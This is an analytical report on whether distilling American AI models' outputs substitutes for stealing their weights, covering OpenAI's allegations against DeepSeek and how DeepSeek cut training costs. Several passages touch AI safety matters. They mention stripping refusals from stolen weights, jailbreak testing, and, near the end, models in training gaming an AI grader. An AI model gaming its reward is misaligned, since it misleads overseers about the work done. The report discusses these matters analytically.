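# Distillation and independent innovation as substitutes for stealing AI model weights

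## The claim that stealing weights is unnecessary

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The American companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Weight security means measures that stop outsiders and disloyal employees from copying the weights. Its supporters want companies to have far more of it, largely because they fear theft by foreign states, above all China.

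Since early 2025, when OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, some people have argued that Chinese developers have little need to steal weights if they can catch up by training on the outputs of American models or by finding cheaper ways to build their own. In that case, protecting the weights would be less useful than its supporters think. This report calls that argument the substitution claim. Evaluating it requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and what an outsider can learn from using one.

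### Weights, answers and training

The weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). A file that size fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model, train it further, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

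Customers of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send requests through a paid interface, called an API, and receive the text that the model produces. They generally do not see the probabilities it gave to the words it didn't choose, and they seldom see its full reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that companies usually obscure this working. People who want to copy a model's abilities try to get the model to reveal it.

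A customer can still save the answers and train another model on them. This is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The word originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that three Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher rates one next word at 60 percent and another at 30, the student learns both figures, whereas an API customer sees only the word the teacher chose. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better. Much of that practice is legitimate, as when Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the terms of use of the company that owns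 the teacher.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare unauthorized distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a rival's best dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. The comparison is a good one, but the owner still needs a kitchen, just as a developer still needs computing power to train the student model. The student's quality depends partly on how many answers the developer can collect and partly on how much computing power it has for training.

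Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of words of text, predicting the next fragment of a word at each point. The training software adjusts the weights to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. This process gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used for pretraining grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024.

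A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. Distillation fits most naturally at this stage, because a stronger model can write millions of these examples, while human experts write them slowly and at some expense.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the software adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. This requires a way to score the attempts, but no example answers. The stage now takes a lot of computing power. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much on it as on pretraining when it built Grok 4. Distillation gives less direct help here. A developer can use another company's model to judge the attempts, as *Responding to AI Distillation Without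 Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out, but the attempts still run on the developer's own chips. The AI researcher Beren writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that answers from a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) are also useful in the later part of pretraining, because they give the student a start in reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

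Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of this.

### What a rival can take

Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. On April 22, 2026, she testified at a Senate hearing on Chinese theft of American technology. Distillation was in the news, and she wanted the senators to see it as one threat among several. She divided what a rival can take from an AI company into the models and the three things that go into making them.

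| Category | What it covers | Theft that Toner cites |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The weights | None |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models | In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of its technology |
| Training data | Text collections, expert-written examples, ratings of answers, AI-generated text | In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of data to US developers |
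| Hardware | Chips and chip designs | Linwei Ding, convicted in January 2026, took files on Google's AI chips |

An algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and it often leaks when a researcher changes jobs. Chip designs are of little use to a thief without access to an advanced chip factory. Distillation belongs mainly in the training data category, since it is chiefly a way of producing examples to train on. It can let a Chinese developer speed up or skip parts of its own work, but in Toner's words it "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". A thief who stole the weights would not need the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for training. Toner reports broad agreement that frontier companies should therefore protect their weights before anything else.

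Her examples include no theft of a frontier model's weights, although Chinese developers had by then stayed close behind American ones for more than a year. This is some evidence that they did not need to steal any, but it is not strong, because a company can have a break-in that the public never hears about, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

People disagree about how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main cause and said that public information could not show how much it contributed. Beren calls it far from the primary driver. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US government to punish the companies responsible, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed", partly because another model's outputs can interact badly with the rest of a developer's training data.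 By contrast, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

Which side is right matters, even though the substitution claim counts distillation and independent research together, because only a developer that relies on its own research can carry on if American companies cut it off. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill?* predicts that a permanent cut-off would temporarily set back some Chinese developers, small independent ones more than large technology companies with their own data. If the agencies are right, the setback would be deeper, and American companies could partly withdraw the substitute for theft.

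### The argument step by step

Written out, the substitution claim runs as follows:

1. Rivals can get close to the frontier by lawful or semi-lawful means.
2. Theft would therefore add little.
3. Heavy weight security is costly.
4. So companies and governments should spend less on it.

Distillation is aptly called "semi-lawful." A distiller uses a model's answers without breaking into the company's systems or seeing inside the model. Sokhansanj reviews the possible charges under American law and finds most of them weak. Copyright does not cover machine-written text, and answers that any account holder can obtain are hardly trade secrets. Breaking a website's terms of use is a breach of contract but, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, not usually a computer crime. Distillers run a more serious risk when they open accounts under false names or evade a ban.

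The premise that rivals can get close has good support, even from people who strongly favour guarding American technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Amodei was arguing for a crackdown on distillation and had a strong incentive to exaggerate its power, so the limit he put on it deserves some weight.

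Brundage argues that restricting access to the weights means fewer employees can work on the model, and that dividing up information means fewer people see each research problem. A company that slowed its research by half for security would lose its market or its staff to competitors, and it could not demand security clearances from everyone because so many of its researchers are not US citizens. But he thinks protecting weights in particular could be only a modest burden. The files are very large, so a data centre can limit how fast anything of that size leaves, and almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to them. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the few most capable or sensitive models.

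The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that rivals can stay close without stealing weights to saying that theft would add little. Here its proponents switch between three different claims: that a rival can follow released models without theft, that theft would add nothing, and that money spent on security would do more good elsewhere.

### Following without theft

Many defend the modest claim that a rival can follow released models without stealing them. Beren holds it, and so in effect do Amodei and Toner, who both also demand better protection of American technology. Those two positions are consistent because distillation requires querying the model being imitated. A rival can begin only when a company puts a model on sale, and it can't distill a model that the company keeps to itself.

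Independent research has no such limit in principle, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to doubt that it will carry developers with few chips into the lead. Most of the notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect developers with fewer chips to innovate much faster. This is a tendency, and a single good idea could be an exception to it. For now, it suggests that both distillation and independent research will leave these developers some way behind the leader.

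### Theft that would add nothing

Stealing weights can still be valuable even if a developer could stay only a few months behind without theft. A thief gains those months, can take a model that its developer has never released, and can run and alter the original instead of an approximation. The research organisation RAND wrote in its 2024 report on securing weights that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

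No prominent author appears to argue that distillation works well enough to make stealing weights pointless. The argument appears mostly in the writing of people who reject it. Brundage raises it on behalf of an unnamed opponent, asking why anyone should protect the weights of a model that a rival can distill. He replies that even if DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's o1 model, its own R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests, and that attackers will probably still want the actual weights in some cases. He adds that doubts about the value of protecting today's models are no reason to delay building the tools to protect later ones.

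The closest thing to a real defence of this claim is *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, security engineer Alec Muffett's January 2025 reply to the RAND report. RAND had argued that protecting frontier models would become more important as they grew more capable. Muffett argues that it will become less important, drawing on the history of Unix and not mentioning distillation. AT&T owned Unix and licensed its source code to universities under strict terms, which people largely ignored. The struggle to control the code lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free replacement, became good enough that the secret code lost its value. Muffett expects the same to happen with AI and advises companies to compete by publishing and moving fast.

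The history of Unix suggests that secret code can lose its value in the long run, once a free replacement is good enough. But that took about twenty years, and the present dispute is about leads of a few months at a frontier that keeps moving. The newest model's weights may well remain worth stealing even as older models' weights become as worthless as old Unix code.

A separate, more limited reason to doubt the value of theft is that stolen weights still need chips to run on. Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, while the computing power spent on running models grows a hundredfold. Running costs would then be far higher than training costs, and a thief would save only the training costs. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state short of chips, such as Russia, could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model.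 Ord concludes only that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat". He makes an exception for a thief who wants excellent answers to a few questions, for example about chemical or biological weapons, because the running costs would be small.

### Security money better spent elsewhere

The remaining claim, about priorities, has serious defenders, though they write about keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands in general, not about weight security specifically. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a hostile state can match the most advanced AI within months, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and there is no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. If restrictions would delay such a state by only months, they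 argue, governments should put their effort into resilience by testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, paying people to report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Toner made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone else. She also urged Congress, in her Senate testimony, to push AI companies towards better security. The two positions are consistent, because a theft of the weights can end a buffer early, before the hospital or the power company has finished its repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

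When rivals follow closely, weight security is worth less because the lead it protects is shorter. Whether to spend money on it also depends on how much the remaining months of lead are worth to defenders, and on how much it would cost a company to protect only a handful of models, as Brundage proposes.

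## OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on its outputs

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that in DeepSeek's own tests R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on 5 of 11 benchmarks. OpenAI had launched o1 only four months before. American share prices fell sharply after R1's release, and within days OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had caught up partly by using OpenAI's models.

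### The accusation of January 2025

Bloomberg, as quoted by 404 Media, reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without authorization. OpenAI then told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model to train competitor*. Such distillation would breach OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence, investingLive (2025) noted. It also said that no company could make a direct copy of ChatGPT, Gizmodo reported.

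David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News on January 28 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". Fortune (2025) reported that he did not describe the evidence. Two days later, O'Brien and Chan (2025) wrote in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed anything specific.

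In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, quoted that finding to the same committee and added that independent reporting had corroborated it (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He cites a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and the Fortune story about Sacks's remark. Both repeat what OpenAI and Sacks had said, so they do little to confirm the finding.

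### The letter of February 2026

OpenAI gave more detail in a letter to the House committee on February 12, 2026. It wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions. According to the extracts in The News, they reached the models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and by other means that hid where the requests came from. A router here is a business that passes customers' requests to an AI company under its own account, so the company doesn't see the customer's. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, for distillation. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property to Train its Own Models* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, lists unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services as another route.

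The purpose was to train the next generation of R1, according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). According to Mahmood's testimony, OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" in which Chinese developers used its models to write examples, filter training data and rate answers in place of people. Such ratings are useful in reinforcement learning when a task has no answer key, such as writing an essay or giving advice. OpenAI also said it had seen similar behaviour from several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and had traced some attempts to Russia.

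By then, OpenAI had restricted access and put defences in place against people who misuse its outputs. NDTV observed that the letter suggests these measures had not solved the problem, because DeepSeek's employees had allegedly found "new, obfuscated methods" of evading them. Blocking distillation completely is difficult because OpenAI wants to keep allowing some kinds of it. OpenAI asked the government to work with the industry on norms and best practices for defence. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, treated the original accusation as settled, saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

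The letter is much more specific than the statements of January 2025, but the conduct it describes mostly seems to date from the year after R1 came out. The letter makes it more plausible that DeepSeek had also collected OpenAI's outputs before R1's release, but doesn't prove it, since a company can start distilling after its first success. The three American agencies' joint advisory of September 2026 went much further.

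### DeepSeek's answer

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to reporters' questions about the letter. DeepSeek had given its fullest reply to the allegation five months earlier, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model, the pretrained model on which they built R1, had learned from the web, including whatever AI-written text was already there.

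Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that the pretraining data for the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, consisted of "plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data". But they noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. They say they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining, when developers usually use their best data. Nature's supplementary file, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has the same wording.

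Together, these statements deny deliberate distillation in pretraining and in the reasoning examples, but they leave out some of the other data. R1's supervised fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 200,000 covered non-reasoning tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model. The R1 paper does not say who or what wrote the reused examples. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs directly, it could have done so here without contradicting what it told the referees.

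Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's denial, because the company did not publish its training data with the paper. The revised version states that the referees received the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as an attachment, and that the public can find the data at an address given only as "xxx". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that the denial was as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought it probably did not need to, because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and got good results. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* is more critical and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

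### Account records, self-descriptions and style

OpenAI's account records are potentially the best evidence of distillation. They can show who opened an account, what that person asked and how often. Thousands of varied mathematics problems, each with a request for a worked solution, would strongly suggest that somebody was building a training set. But the records end when the customer receives the answers, so they cannot show whether a particular model was trained on those answers. Proving that would require comparing OpenAI's records with DeepSeek's training data, neither of which is public.

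Automated queries also have ordinary uses, such as evaluating models. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They gave GPT-4o a safety test of 9,330 questions in 50 languages. They also tested GPT-4o and o1 on harmful questions combined with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model out of refusing. Another of their benchmarks, ArenaHard, uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Running such tests requires code that sends thousands of requests to OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, a researcher there would probably have to use an intermediary for any purpose. Automated access from a disguised source therefore breaks OpenAI's rules but is weak evidence of distillation. The contents of the requests would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI may well have based its accusation on them.

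DeepSeek-V3 often told users that it was ChatGPT. Mahmood takes this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but a simpler explanation is that V3 learned the answer from web pages. By 2024 people had posted enormous numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, in articles, forums and free collections of training examples. In these conversations, the assistant says it is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, when asked what it is. A model with many such pages in its pretraining data will tend to give the same answer until its developer fine-tunes it on examples with the right name. DeepSeek's list of fine-tuning data for R1 includes a category called "self-cognition", which presumably serves this purpose.

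A model's statement about its own identity is therefore poor evidence of whether its developer distilled OpenAI's models. A developer who has never sent OpenAI a request can end up with a model that calls itself ChatGPT, and one who did distill can delete the name from the collected answers.

Similarity of style has much the same weakness. Models tend to repeat certain phrases and ways of opening an answer or laying out a list, and a student picks these up from its teacher. It can also pick them up from web pages containing the teacher's text, or from human annotators who used ChatGPT. A sudden change in style would be stronger evidence, for instance if successive versions of a model on the same base resembled first one company's models and then another's, because the web changes too slowly to explain that. Some developers claimed that DeepSeek had used Google's Gemini for its mid-2025 update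 of R1. The FDD brief mentions the claim but gives no evidence for it.

Mahmood also argues from timing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and he thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation naturally would. This argument is suggestive at best, because developers who read American papers and try methods that recently worked at American labs would also follow at a fairly steady distance. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

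### The reasoning that o1 did not show

One technical objection to the idea that R1 got its reasoning from o1 is that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and showed customers only the final answer and a summary of the working. A student model learns to reason by imitation when it trains on the whole trace, including the false starts, checks and changes of approach. If it trains only on the fact that the answer to a problem is 12, it learns very little about how to solve the next one.

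DeepSeek could still have benefited from o1. It could have used o1's final answers as an answer key for problems that lacked one, then used reinforcement learning to reward attempts that matched. The short, tidy solutions o1 gave customers could have been used to teach a model to present its results well. Persistent prompting might also have extracted some of o1's hidden reasoning. But none of these methods would have let DeepSeek simply train a model on o1's reasoning, as it could have done with a model that displayed its traces.

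DeepSeek attributes R1's reasoning ability to reinforcement learning. Before R1, it trained a model called R1-Zero by giving V3-Base problems in mathematics, programming and science and rewarding attempts that reached the right answer in the required format. It gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek reported a score of 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

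R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers began R1's training with a few thousand traces that were easier to read. The origin of these traces is disputed. Mahmood cites the R1 paper for his statement that DeepSeek probably used a few accounts to collect a few thousand samples, but the paper gives a different origin. Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero produce several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and legible. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to tidy the language, and human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to use R1-Zero, which was nearly as good as o1 at competition mathematics and whose working it could see in full.

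The difference between R1-Zero and the finished R1 gives some idea of what imitation could have contributed, because R1-Zero went through no supervised fine-tuning at all. These are DeepSeek's figures:

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, percent correct | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, percent correct | 75.8 | 71.5 |
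| Codeforces | Competitive programming, percentile among human entrants | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval | Obeying exact instructions, percent of prompts | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of chat answers, percent of comparisons won | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The later stages of training made R1-Zero a much better assistant and a better programmer, but they barely improved its mathematics and slightly lowered its science score. Those stages included more reinforcement learning, so the gains can't all be attributed to fine-tuning. If DeepSeek included OpenAI's answers in the fine-tuning data, those answers probably helped the model follow instructions and write pleasant replies more than they helped with hard reasoning.

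An outside test by ARC Prize, which runs a competition built on visual puzzles meant to defeat memorization, supports the same conclusion. R1-Zero, R1 and o1 on its low-compute setting all scored around 15 to 20 percent, against 5 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek has published R1-Zero's weights, so others can confirm how well it reasons, but not how DeepSeek trained it.

OpenAI's models could still have contributed through pretraining. Reinforcement learning strengthens good attempts that a model already makes occasionally, so it works better on a base model that has seen plenty of worked solutions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base had seen many of these on the web, and OpenAI's models presumably wrote some of them. To test whether this mattered, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Chinese model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After this training,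 it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason this way without seeing any of o1's outputs. It does not rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were widespread on the web by August 2024. It also cannot show how much of R1's performance depended on AI-written text in V3-Base's pretraining data, because 22.3 percent is far below R1's 79.8 percent. Nobody has published a measurement of that dependence, which would require pretraining a second V3-Base on data without any AI-written text and would be very expensive.

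### If the allegation is wholly or partly true

If everything OpenAI has alleged is true, and DeepSeek also gathered OpenAI's outputs in bulk to make R1, the case would be an example of a rival following a released model without stealing its weights. DeepSeek would have matched o1 on many tests within months, using answers that OpenAI sold. But it would have depended on OpenAI for part of its progress, and better policing of accounts might have slowed it down. DeepSeek would also have had to do much of the work itself. Because o1's traces were hidden, it still needed a strong base model, a working reinforcement learning method and the chips to run it.

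The public evidence better fits a weaker version of the allegation, in which V3-Base was trained on a lot of text from OpenAI's models that was already on the web, DeepSeek perhaps used some OpenAI answers to improve its chat models, and its employees collected outputs more systematically after R1's success. If so, DeepSeek mostly developed R1's reasoning itself, and closing the suspicious accounts in 2024 would have made R1 a somewhat worse assistant but barely changed its mathematical ability. American companies would then find it harder to slow DeepSeek by restricting access to their models, since they can't remove what is already on the web or stop DeepSeek from doing research.

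The weaker version therefore supports the substitution claim more strongly than the full allegation does, at least for models already on sale. Neither version involves stolen weights, and neither is much evidence of how useful stolen weights would have been to DeepSeek. With o1's weights, DeepSeek could have had the model itself, including the hidden traces, as soon as OpenAI finished training it.

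## How DeepSeek cut the cost of training

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, so most of the computing power behind R1 went into V3, which the company released in December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.576 million, while a frontier model could cost an American company tens or hundreds of millions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the low cost to designing the model, the training software and the use of the hardware together.

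DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, DeepSeek fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware.

### Where the savings come from

In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter, or weight, helps process every token (a word or a fragment of one). V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, while a shared part handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. These are called its active parameters.

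Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably have been more capable than V3. A mixture of experts saves no memory, since the chips must hold all the experts.

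If the router in a mixture-of-experts model keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable offset to each expert's selection score. After each training step, the software lowers the offset for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

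The second technique reduces the memory that attention needs. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. For each earlier token, the model stores "keys", which are used to calculate how relevant the token is, and "values", which hold the information to pass on. It stores many sets of both, so a long text can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, and stores just that list and a small key that records the token's position. DeepSeek had already used this method, called multi-head latent attention, in its previous model, V2. The method helps in serving customers and in reinforcement learning, when the model writes many long attempts and memory limits how many it can write at once. It makes little difference in pretraining, when the model isn't generating text.

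Third, V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number needs and in theory doubles the chip's speed, but it risks larger rounding errors. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so the software has to scale each set of numbers to fit, and one unusually large number can push the rest of its set towards zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups so that an outlier would affect only its own group.

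DeepSeek's engineers also found that the H800 lost precision when it added up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. They fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of its level when training with 16-bit numbers.

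The fourth technique is to move data between chips while they calculate. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so each token had to travel to the chips holding its experts and back. This took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds data into the model from both ends, so a chip can work on one batch while another is in transit. In the ideal case this doubles the speed, but it requires keeping a second copy of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four machines, because the links between machines were about a third as fast as those inside a machine.

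Llama 3 70B, a dense model that Meta released in April 2024, took about twice as much computing power to train as V3 and does significantly worse on benchmarks. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, since Llama lacks many of V3's innovations. Algorithmic progress probably explains most of the difference, but V3's web data was also newer, running to July 2024, so it probably contained more text written by AI models.

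### The $5.6 million calculation

The calculation is in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens that makes 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stages 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

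R1 has a published cost of its own. In September 2025 CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training it. That figure covers only the work done after V3-Base was finished, so the full cost of the training runs is the sum of the two:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 preparation for longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
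| V3 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing R1's fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable and did not require secret chips or exceptional efficiency. An H800 can in theory perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ over the reported pretraining hours. V3 needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the chips ran at about 23 percent of their theoretical speed, the same figure that Epoch AI reached. Other large training runs commonly reach at least that percentage.

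DeepSeek pointed out that the $5.576 million leaves out its earlier research and experiments. Those probably cost more than the final run, since final training runs took up less than half of the spending on computing power for research and development at all three companies that Epoch AI examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The figure also leaves out the training of a model from the R1 series, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 in the last stage. The five thousand GPU-hours for that stage cannot have covered training the R1 model, since R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many.

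The published cost of R1 also excludes salaries. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even at junior rates, the 18 would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, at least six times the published cost.

The rental price includes only V3's share of the chips' cost, but DeepSeek used its own cluster, and somebody had to buy the whole cluster first. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total capital spending at about $1.6 billion, according to Synthesis AI. This outside estimate covers the whole company, so it is not the true cost of V3 either.

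Finally, the calculation leaves out the cost of data. It excludes any fees DeepSeek's employees paid if they collected OpenAI's answers in bulk, and the price of any training examples DeepSeek bought. The only evidence on such purchases is an unverified story about expert-labelled data, repeated in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. In that story, an American company pays about $10 million for a set of examples and has exclusive use of it for a month or two, after which Chinese developers buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. The story names Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax as buyers and does not mention DeepSeek, but one purchase of that size would add 18 to 36 percent to V3's published cost.

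The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knew exactly how to do it and could rent 2,000 well-connected chips. A newcomer would have to spend far more. The figure still means that a company with good engineers and a fairly modest cluster could produce a strong base model in two months.

### How R1-Zero learned from checkable answers

To turn V3-Base into a reasoning model, DeepSeek needed problems whose answers software could check. Its collection contained 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 faulty programs to repair, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

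For a mathematics question, the software compares the model's final answer with the correct one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. The model earns a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its working and its answer between the right markers. No reward depends on how the model reasons. DeepSeek decided against having another AI model grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

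R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times, and the software scored the attempts against one another. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if a model solves a problem in one of four attempts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring the format reward. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

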